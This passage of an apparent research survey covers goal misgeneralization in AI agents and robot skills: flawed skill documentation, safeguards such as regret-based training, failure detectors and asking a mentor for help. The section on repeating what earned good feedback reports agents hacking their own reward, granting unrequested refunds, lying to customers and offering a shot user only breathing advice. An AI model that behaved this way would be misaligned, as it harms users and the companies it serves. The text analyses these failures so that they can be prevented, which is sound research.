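| Model | No skill | Flawed skill | Repaired skill | Followed the flaw into failure | Recovered |
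|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.534 | 0.741 | 0.877 | 44 | 40 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.498 | 0.707 | 0.792 | 35 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.689 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 18 | 82 |

The agents read the skill in 97% of runs, so the models differed mainly in what they did afterwards. In 97 of the 441 runs, the agent followed the flaw and failed, and in 155 it recovered. In another 103, the agent failed the relevant check even with the repaired skill, and in the remaining 86 it did not use the flaw or the flaw made no difference. The agents did better with the flawed skills than with none, so deleting every skill with a known flaw would have made them worse.

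The most harmful type was the over-promise, where the documentation describes something the code doesn't do. It accounted for 41 of the 97 failures, and Haiku relied on the documentation and failed in half of its runs with such skills. When documentation and code contradicted each other outright, the agents recovered in 13 of 18 runs, probably because an agent can spot a contradiction by reading but may discover a missing function only by checking the output.

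When a skill's description over-promises, the skill's nominal effect differs from its actual effect. But the description can be false without anything having learned a proxy goal.

These results are compatible with those of Dong and colleagues, who started from failures and traced them back to the skill. That method can't show how often an imperfect skill does harm. Fan and colleagues started from flaws and looked for the failures they caused, but they wrote their tasks to trigger each flaw and make it hard to work around, so their failure rates don't carry over to everyday use. They also looked only for contradictions among a skill's files or between the skill and the software and services it relies on. The example with no model settings could be consistent with the rest of its skill and still mislead the agent.

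### Repeating what earned good feedback

An agent can also go wrong by imitating its own successes. For *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues wrote 40 tests about sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven models. In the main set-up, the agent received six remembered cases, three successes and three failures, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of the tests, leading models of the time repeated the kind of action that had succeeded before, against the interests of the user or the company. Without the memories, none of the models did so in any test.

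#### Refunds

In one example, a customer-service agent offers refunds that nobody requested. Whether it has a proxy goal depends on what the experimenters told it to achieve. The service prompt defined success as a customer satisfaction score of 90 or more, and the memory included how often each action had reached that score. An unrequested refund could easily reach it, so the agent is doing what its feedback favours. The fault is in the feedback signal, which omits the cost to the company. Shao and colleagues call the behaviour "deployment-time reward hacking".

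In another simulation, the agent built up its own memory over 100 rounds of customer service. Its behaviour on a set of test requests was stable until round 60 and then deteriorated sharply. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, which is the same fault because the wrong action was rated well. The problem is explicit in another of the paper's prompts, which has a simulated customer asking about a drone give a high score only if the seller lies about what the drone can do.

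#### The gunshot wound

The medical example is harder to classify. A user reports having been shot, and the agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, only offers reassurance and suggests deep breathing, because similar replies were stored in its memory as successes. A bleeding patient would presumably not rate this reply highly. If so, it would have scored badly under the old feedback, and the agent competently repeated an action that had merely accompanied good outcomes in milder cases.

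This is the closest of these cases to goal misgeneralization. It differs from the coin and maze experiments because the experimenters wrote the memories by hand and the model's weights never changed, so any generalising happened while the model read its prompt. The experimenters also didn't score the reply by the earlier standard, which would have distinguished a proxy goal from a poor signal.

#### The de-identification tool

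In another case, a user asked an agent to remove personal identifiers from customer data. The agent wrote and stored a tool that removed a fixed list of identifiers, such as names and phone numbers. It later used the tool on medical records, but the tool left in ages and postal codes that could reveal who the patients were.

For a planner, this case is very similar to the fetching skill. The tool's name implies that its output is anonymous, the code runs without error, and the next step may not detect that the result is wrong. The cause, however, is an outdated assumption in the code. The list suited the first request, and the tool could not learn anything from it. The case illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often it occurs, since it was one of five that the experimenters devised by hand. In the second request, they even mentioned a tight deadline and urged the agent to use its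 existing capabilities.

#### An instruction to think again

Shao and colleagues told agents that their memories were for reference only and that they must decide independently from the current context. In the tests with remembered feedback, this instruction lowered the average rate of harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4%, which is still about half. The same instruction would not have changed the robot's fetching skill, so a stored memory constrains the model less than a trained policy does.

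### Why the defect is still there next time

Suppose the user notices the ages and postal codes in the medical records and asks the agent to remove them. The agent deletes both columns, which fixes the problem for this task. But the stored tool still has its old list, so the next person to request anonymous medical data may also receive ages and postal codes.

Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, call defects that persist in a skill library *skill technical debt*, after the programmers' term for shortcuts that cause extra work later. They distinguish maintaining the library from making repairs during a task. Such repairs change the current plan or output but not the library, so the next task can run into the same defect.

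When an agent recovers from a flaw in a stored skill, the flaw remains until someone edits the file. In the runs where Fan and colleagues' agents recovered, they first spent an average of 12.3 turns on the wrong path. If DeepSeek met similar flaws in 100 later tasks and behaved as it did in the experiment, it would recover about 56 times and follow the flaw into failure about 12 times. Recovery can also hide the problem, because a log that records only final results would count those 56 tasks as successes for the skill.

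SkillOps maintains the skill library. It stores each skill with its preconditions, operation, output, known ways of failing and a *validator*, which checks the output. Using records of past runs, it merges duplicates, repairs or retires weak skills, and adds missing validators. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the full system succeeded on 79.5% of tasks, compared with 70.6% for the best alternative. Without library maintenance, it succeeded on 71.9%. When Song and colleagues gave the maintained library to seven other agents, the gains were smaller, ranging from 0 to 2.9 percentage points.

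A task counted as a success if the agent's planned sequence of actions exactly matched a reference sequence. The experiment therefore tested how skills were chosen and ordered, but not whether maintenance corrects what a skill does. The signals that trigger maintenance include logged failures, low use, missing validators and mismatched data types. A de-identification tool that always finishes and returns a valid table would not trigger most of these. If it had no validator, SkillOps could copy one from a matching skill, but a validator written for customer data might check only for names and phone numbers, and would pass medical records that still contained other identifying details.

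## Repairs to the skill, its model and the checks on it

An engineer can repair the de-identification tool by adding ages and postal codes to its list, but a trained robot skill has no such list. Its developers can change how they train it, correct the planner's prediction of what it does, or check its results before the plan continues. Only changes to the training remove the skill's proxy goal. The other two repairs leave the goal in place and are meant to keep it from spoiling plans.

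### Training where the skill does worst

Ordinary training maximises an average, so a skill can lose every reward in a rare situation and still score well. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines an alternative in which an *adversary*, a program that chooses the training levels, looks for those where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. This shortfall is the policy's *regret*:

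$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

If the red cup is off its shelf on ten mornings in a thousand, a skill that always goes to the shelf scores 0.99 on average. But its regret is 1 on each of those ten mornings, so the adversary would fill the training with such mornings until the skill learned to look for the cup. This doesn't require anyone to identify the shelf as the proxy beforehand.

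High regret is a better target for the adversary than low return. In a kitchen with no red cup, every skill gets zero reward, so an adversary that looks for low returns would keep choosing that kitchen even though the skill can't learn anything from it. An adversary that looks for high regret would have no reason to choose it, because the regret there is zero.

Theorem 2 concerns any policy $\pi$ whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable. For every such policy,

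$$V^R(\pi;\text{deployment}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\text{deployment}) - \varepsilon.$$

The theorem assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in, so a single policy could be optimal in every level, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most $\varepsilon$ therefore loses at most $\varepsilon$ in deployment, however often each level occurs. If the policy can't observe everything, such as when the cup is behind a closed door, the bound increases by the regret that no policy could avoid.

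The guarantee holds only if the adversary can choose the distinguishing levels and the reward is correct in those levels. A simulator without a dishwasher offers no protection against errors with cups in dishwashers. If the reward is given for any cup, a skill that brings the blue one has no regret, so the adversary cannot find the error.

### Regret-based training in the gridworlds

The paper compared two kinds of adversary with ordinary training in its small mazes. Robust prioritised level replay samples levels from the ordinary mixture and stores those with the highest estimated regret, so the agent can practise on them again. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the stored levels. Both adversaries use an estimate of the best possible return to estimate regret. The practical estimate was the highest return the agent had earned in that level, and the ideal one came from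 an algorithm that solved the maze exactly.

In the cheese maze, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to have the cheese away from its usual corner, while all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three environments at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

The methods mostly failed because they did not find the right levels or did not recognise them. Level replay can't repeat a level it has never sampled, so it became less reliable as distinguishing levels became rarer. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the experimenters allowed such edits, ACCEL could prevent the failure even when the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels.

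The third environment was a keys-and-chests maze where chests were plentiful in ordinary levels but rare in distinguishing ones. ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse there than ordinary training. When chests are rare, an agent seldom earns a high return by chance, so the highest return so far was well below the best possible return, and levels where the agent did badly appeared to have little regret.

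This problem may be smaller for a single skill, because its best possible result is often easy to work out. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of simulated household tasks that includes only scenes a scripted planner with full information could complete. If the skill fails in a scene that such a planner completes, its regret there is high. But the gridworld agents were flat, and nobody has yet shown that this training gives a planner safer skills to call.

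### Making the movement depend on the instruction

Many VLAs learn from demonstrations without a reward, so there is no return from which to calculate regret. Lian and colleagues instead changed what the robot learns from existing demonstrations. Their method, LangForce, favours movements that make the instruction $\ell$ easier to guess than it is from the image $v$ alone. It scores a movement $a$ by

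$$S(a) = \log \frac{P(\ell \mid v, a)}{P(\ell \mid v)}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the score also measures how much more likely the movement is given the image and the instruction than given the image alone. Suppose a scene contains a red cup and a blue cup, and people request each equally often. If the arm goes to a different cup for each request, seeing its movement raises the chance of guessing the request correctly from one half to nearly one. If the arm always goes to the same cup, the chance stays at one half.

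LangForce adds 64 learned tokens to the network that collect the information used to produce movement. During training, the network processes each example twice. The tokens come before the instruction in one pass, so they can use only the image, and after it in the other, so they can use both. Training teaches the network to predict the demonstrated movement in both passes. It also rewards tokens that make the instruction easier to predict than it is from the image alone. The finished robot runs only the pass that includes the instruction, so the method doesn't slow it down.

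| Test | Ordinary training | LangForce |
|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv, four simulated tasks | 55.2% | 66.5% |
| RoboCasa, 24 simulated tasks | 47.8% | 52.6% |
| Real arm, one block in a familiar colour | 21 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Real arm, one block in an unfamiliar colour | 2 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Real arm, four kinds of vegetable | 71 of 120 | 97 of 120 |

On SimplerEnv, adding the tokens without the new training objective raised success only to 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the objective. The results give success rates but not how often the arm went to the wrong object, so some of the improvement could come from better grasping. The method also remained weak with unfamiliar colours, succeeding in 3 of 30 trials when there were two such blocks to put away.

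LangForce can't supply information that the demonstrations lack. If a scene always comes with the same instruction, no movement can make that instruction easier to guess. Lian and colleagues say the more fundamental solution is to collect ambiguous scenes, where several instructions make sense. Their vegetable demonstrations were ambiguous in this way because all four vegetables were in the same scene.

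LangForce's objective also doesn't distinguish going to the right object from going to its old location. If an arm goes to the soup's usual place when asked for soup and to the butter's usual place when asked for butter, its movements identify the instruction perfectly, even when the objects have moved. LangForce should therefore help more with the scene shortcut than with the instruction shortcut that the π models took. Fixing the instruction shortcut requires demonstrations with moved objects or a correction such as Zhang and colleagues' guidance, which weakens the instruction's direct effect on the arm's movements.

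### Correcting the planner's prediction

If developers can't retrain a skill, they can correct the planner's model of it by recording what the skill does in use. The correction depends heavily on how they combine new runs with old ones.

Suppose the vial robot's model is based on 1,000 training runs, of which 950 ended with the right vial and 50 halted. In its next 100 runs, the requested vial is in its usual slot 20 times. The robot fetches the right vial 19 times and the wrong one 76 times, and halts 5 times. Pooling all 1,100 runs gives an 88% chance of the right vial. The planner would value the whole plan at about 0.73 and still prefer it to asking the technician, which is worth 0.5. Using only the new runs gives 19%, and the planner would stop sending the robot.

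The skill succeeded in 19 of 20 runs when the vial was in its slot and in 0 of 80 when it wasn't, so a model that separates the runs by this condition avoids both mistakes.

However, a person has to choose that feature, or a program has to find it. Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of cases, so ten features give 1,024 cases, most with little or no data. Small samples are also unreliable. A skill that works a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of failing all ten of ten runs. The log for every run must include which vial the robot actually fetched, because a log that copies the name from the command would only confirm the nominal effect.

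Experiments can suggest which features to try. Guru and colleagues tested five robot models on picking up an object surrounded by others. With five or more objects near the target, success fell by over half compared with scenes with none. In a sample of 200 scenes, almost all of the drop in the more cluttered ones came from the models going to the wrong object. A planner could therefore get some warning by counting nearby objects, although these errors needn't come from proxy goals.

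The five models also tended to fail in the same scenes and in the same ways, despite their different designs. Guru and colleagues suspect that the models' shared fine-tuning data is the cause. A planner that learns to avoid one skill may therefore gain little by switching to another trained on the same recordings.

Once the planner stops calling a skill, the skill's model has no new runs to learn from, so it will keep predicting failure even after someone retrains the skill. Occasional test runs would correct the model, preferably in a setting where a wrong vial does no harm.

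### Rejecting subgoals the agent can't reach

Some planners generate their own subgoals, and these can be impossible. Zhao's 2025 thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, adds a *feasibility evaluator* that rejects such subgoals before the agent acts on them. In its main test world, the agent crosses a grid with deadly lava, collects a sword and a shield, and then fights a monster. A generated subgoal might show the agent on an unreachable square enclosed by lava, or without a sword that it has already picked up and can't drop.

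The evaluator estimates $D(s,g)$, the number of steps the agent's current policy will need to get from state $s$ to subgoal $g$. It learns from single steps. If a step leads from $s$ to $s'$, then

$$D(s,g) \leftarrow 1 + D(s',g).$$

The distance is zero once the agent reaches the subgoal and infinite if the episode ends first. For an impossible subgoal, every update adds a step to the estimate and nothing lowers it, so it grows towards infinity. The network outputs probabilities for different numbers of steps, so the planner can work out the chance of arriving within any given number of steps.

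An evaluator trained only on subgoals the agent had reached would have no examples of impossible ones. The thesis therefore takes half of the evaluator's training subgoals from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter from the planner's own generator, including its mistakes.

Zhao ran eight experiments in two gridworlds. In four, Zhao added the evaluator to Skipper and LEAP, agents that choose subgoals before acting. In the sword-and-shield world, about 3% of Skipper's generated subgoals were permanently impossible and about 5% were impossible from the current state. With the evaluator, Skipper pursued such subgoals less often and did better on new tasks. LEAP also improved, though Zhao tested it on an 8 by 8 grid because it failed too often on the original 12 by 12 one. Two more experiments used Dyna, which learns from imagined steps. Rejecting the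 impossible steps improved its performance in training. The last two confirmed that the evaluator could also judge subgoals that cover several neighbouring states.

Whether this would help the vial robot depends on the test for reaching a subgoal. If the subgoal is "holding a vial", the wrong vial counts as success, and the evaluator correctly predicts that the robot can reach it. If the subgoal is "holding the requested vial", and the evaluator has learned from scenes with moved vials, it will predict that this skill never reaches the subgoal, as an accurate skill model would. The evaluator can expose a skill's proxy goal only if the test includes the property that the skill ignores.

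A shorter paper on the same method, *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024), notes another limit. It covers subgoals made of states, but not planners whose targets are more like actions and don't correspond to reaching a particular state.

### Checking which object the robot holds

The planner can also catch a wrong result as it happens. The simplest check is whether the gripper has closed on something. This would have detected the robots that grasped at air where the salad dressing used to be, but it would miss every case where the robot picked up the wrong vial. Detecting those requires comparing the object in the gripper with the request.

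*Guardian* (2025) describes a vision-language model fine-tuned to detect failures in robot manipulation. It flagged 85% of the attempts in which the robot handled the wrong object and raised false alarms in 9% of successful ones. It flagged only 61% of the attempts in which the robot handled the right object but left it in the wrong position or state.

If a check after the fetch were this accurate for vials, and an alarm ended the plan, the average value of the vial plan would rise from −0.51 to only about 0.05. A perfect check would raise it to 0.17. The gap is large because wrong vials are so common in this example that the harm from the 15% the check misses nearly cancels out the benefit of the right ones.

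Detectors tend to be less accurate on data unlike their training data. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 sources. It measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector judges correctly. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best detector, the general-purpose model Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. The five detectors built for robot failures each scored below the general model it was fine-tuned from, some slightly and others clearly.

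Guardian's model, for example, did well on the two sources from its own developers but averaged 0.596 on the other eleven, compared with 0.639 for the model it was based on. A developer who tested it only on data from those two sources would have concluded that the fine-tuning had helped.

Navasardyan and colleagues reviewed errors by hand and found that detectors mostly caught a robot acting on the wrong object but mostly missed physical problems, such as a slipping grasp. This is encouraging for detecting proxy goals, though they didn't count the cases. One of the stronger models also tended to output "success" when the evidence was unclear, and false reports of success were the more damaging kind of error in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

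Gemini's balanced accuracy rose by 2.3 points when it first located the part of the image needed to answer the question and then judged only that part. A similar step might help in the laboratory, where a vial's label takes up a small part of a wide camera image, but cropping can't reveal a label that faces away from the camera.

### When the detector makes the skill's mistake

A detector also learns from examples, and they may contain the same coincidence that led the skill to learn the wrong goal. Suppose that every successful fetch in the detector's training data took the requested vial from its usual slot, and every failed one took a vial from another slot or dropped it. Checking whether the label matches the request then gives the same result on every example as checking whether the vial came from the usual slot. If the detector learns to check the slot, it will accept the wrong vial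 in exactly the scenes where the skill picks it up.

Correct labels don't prevent goal misgeneralization. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict in training is right, the model could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only when the code has errors too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the training data contains no such code.

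A detector's average accuracy can hide such an overlap. If 100 test fetches ended with the wrong vial, 85 from an unusual slot and 15 from the usual one, a detector that checks only the slot would catch 85% of the errors. But this robot's skill always takes its wrong vials from the usual slot, so the detector would catch none of its errors and the vial plan's value would stay negative.

There is some indirect evidence that skills and detectors have trouble in the same situations. Guru and colleagues found that vision-language models had trouble judging recordings from the cluttered scenes where the robots also failed. But cluttered scenes are hard for any system, so this doesn't establish that the models had learned the robots' shortcuts. Establishing that would require testing each detector on the particular mistakes of the skill it monitors.

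Combining several detectors may not add much protection. In FailBench, the detectors' errors overlapped only moderately, yet a majority vote of the best three scored 0.78, versus 0.76 for the best one alone. If all three had learned from scenes with the vials in their slots, they could all accept the same wrong vial.

*I-FailSense* (2025) breaks one such coincidence. Its training data pair each recording of a successful run with its real instruction, labelled as a success, and with a different instruction, labelled as a failure. The images are the same in both cases, so the detector has to use the instruction to tell them apart. This should prevent it from accepting whatever is usual in a scene.

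It wouldn't teach the detector to distinguish a vial from its slot, though. If the blue vial is on the left in every recording, the detector can still learn from a recording paired with "fetch the red vial" that red belongs on the right. The recordings must also include vials in unfamiliar places. In FailBench, a detector from the I-FailSense project scored 0.50, no better than guessing, but the small model it was built on scored hardly any better, so the result is little evidence for or against this way of building data. A barcode reader would be a safer check for the vials, because it can identify them without training on the robot's usual scenes.

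### Asking for help

A robot that recognised an unfamiliar situation could ask someone for help before acting. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tried this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), using a CoinRun agent trained with the coin always at the far right and tested on levels where the coin could be anywhere. Whenever the agent asked for help, a second agent trained on levels like the test ones chose the next action.

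Five of the rules for when to ask used the agent's uncertainty about its next action. All five improved its results, but the agent usually asked at the wall on the far right, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked at the coin, presumably because it was confident about continuing to run.

Trinh and colleagues then used a program that detects unusual inputs to decide when the agent should ask for help, giving it either the raw image or the agent's internal representation of the image. This worked better than the five rules based on uncertainty, especially with the internal representation, but no better than asking at random moments. Random requests also clearly beat the five rules. They were spread over the whole level, so the agent often got help before it had gone wrong.

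To find out how much better a rule could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules directly in the test levels, which a real developer usually couldn't do. Both did far better than random requests. The rule given the raw image triggered help requests in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule given the agent's internal representation triggered them more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%), and mostly near ledges. They concluded that the agent probably didn't represent the coin internally. If so, no monitor that relies on the agent's internal representations could detect that the coin had moved.

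Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, followed this up by testing 23 methods in 19 environments, including video games, gridworlds and simulated robot tasks. No method was the best in more than three environments, and asking at random was again hard to beat. Among rules trained in the test conditions, those that received raw observations did better in 15 of the 19 environments than those limited to the agent's internal information. Their version of CoinRun made the levels harder instead of moving the coin, so these results concern unfamiliar situations in general more than proxy goals.

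Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, when mistakes can't be undone, an agent must in general either keep asking a mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved a related result in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* for agents whose actions permanently change their surroundings.

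The 2025 result relies on the agent transferring what it learns between similar states. For the vial robot, the measure of similarity would have to include the vials' labels. If two scenes count as similar because each has a vial in the usual slot, advice from one could lead to the wrong vial in the other. A simple rule, such as calling the technician whenever the requested vial isn't in its slot, may work better than a general measure of unfamiliarity, but only after someone has discovered what the skill relies on.

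### Repairs for a planner with the wrong goal

The planner that always requests blue-capped vials needs different repairs. Regret-based training could still help if the adversary varied the person's requests and the reward depended on them. The idea behind LangForce might also carry over, since commands that are always "fetch blue" carry no information about the person's request.

A corrected skill model, a feasibility evaluator and a check against the command would all miss this planner's mistake, because its command specified the blue-capped vial. Only a check against the user's original request would catch it.

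Such a check can be made before the robot moves. When *Guardian*'s model checked plans instead of recordings, it caught all the contradictory steps, 88% of steps in the wrong order and 86% of missing steps, but only 63% of steps that named the wrong object. In the earlier example, only 20% of requests are for blue-capped vials. Catching 63% of the wrong plans there without false alarms would raise the average value from −0.51 to −0.08, so leaving the robot switched off would still be better.

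When the check rejects a plan, the rejection should go to a person, or to another planner that learned from requests for vials with all kinds of caps. If the original planner tries again with the same goal, it may keep proposing the blue-capped vial until the check misses it once.
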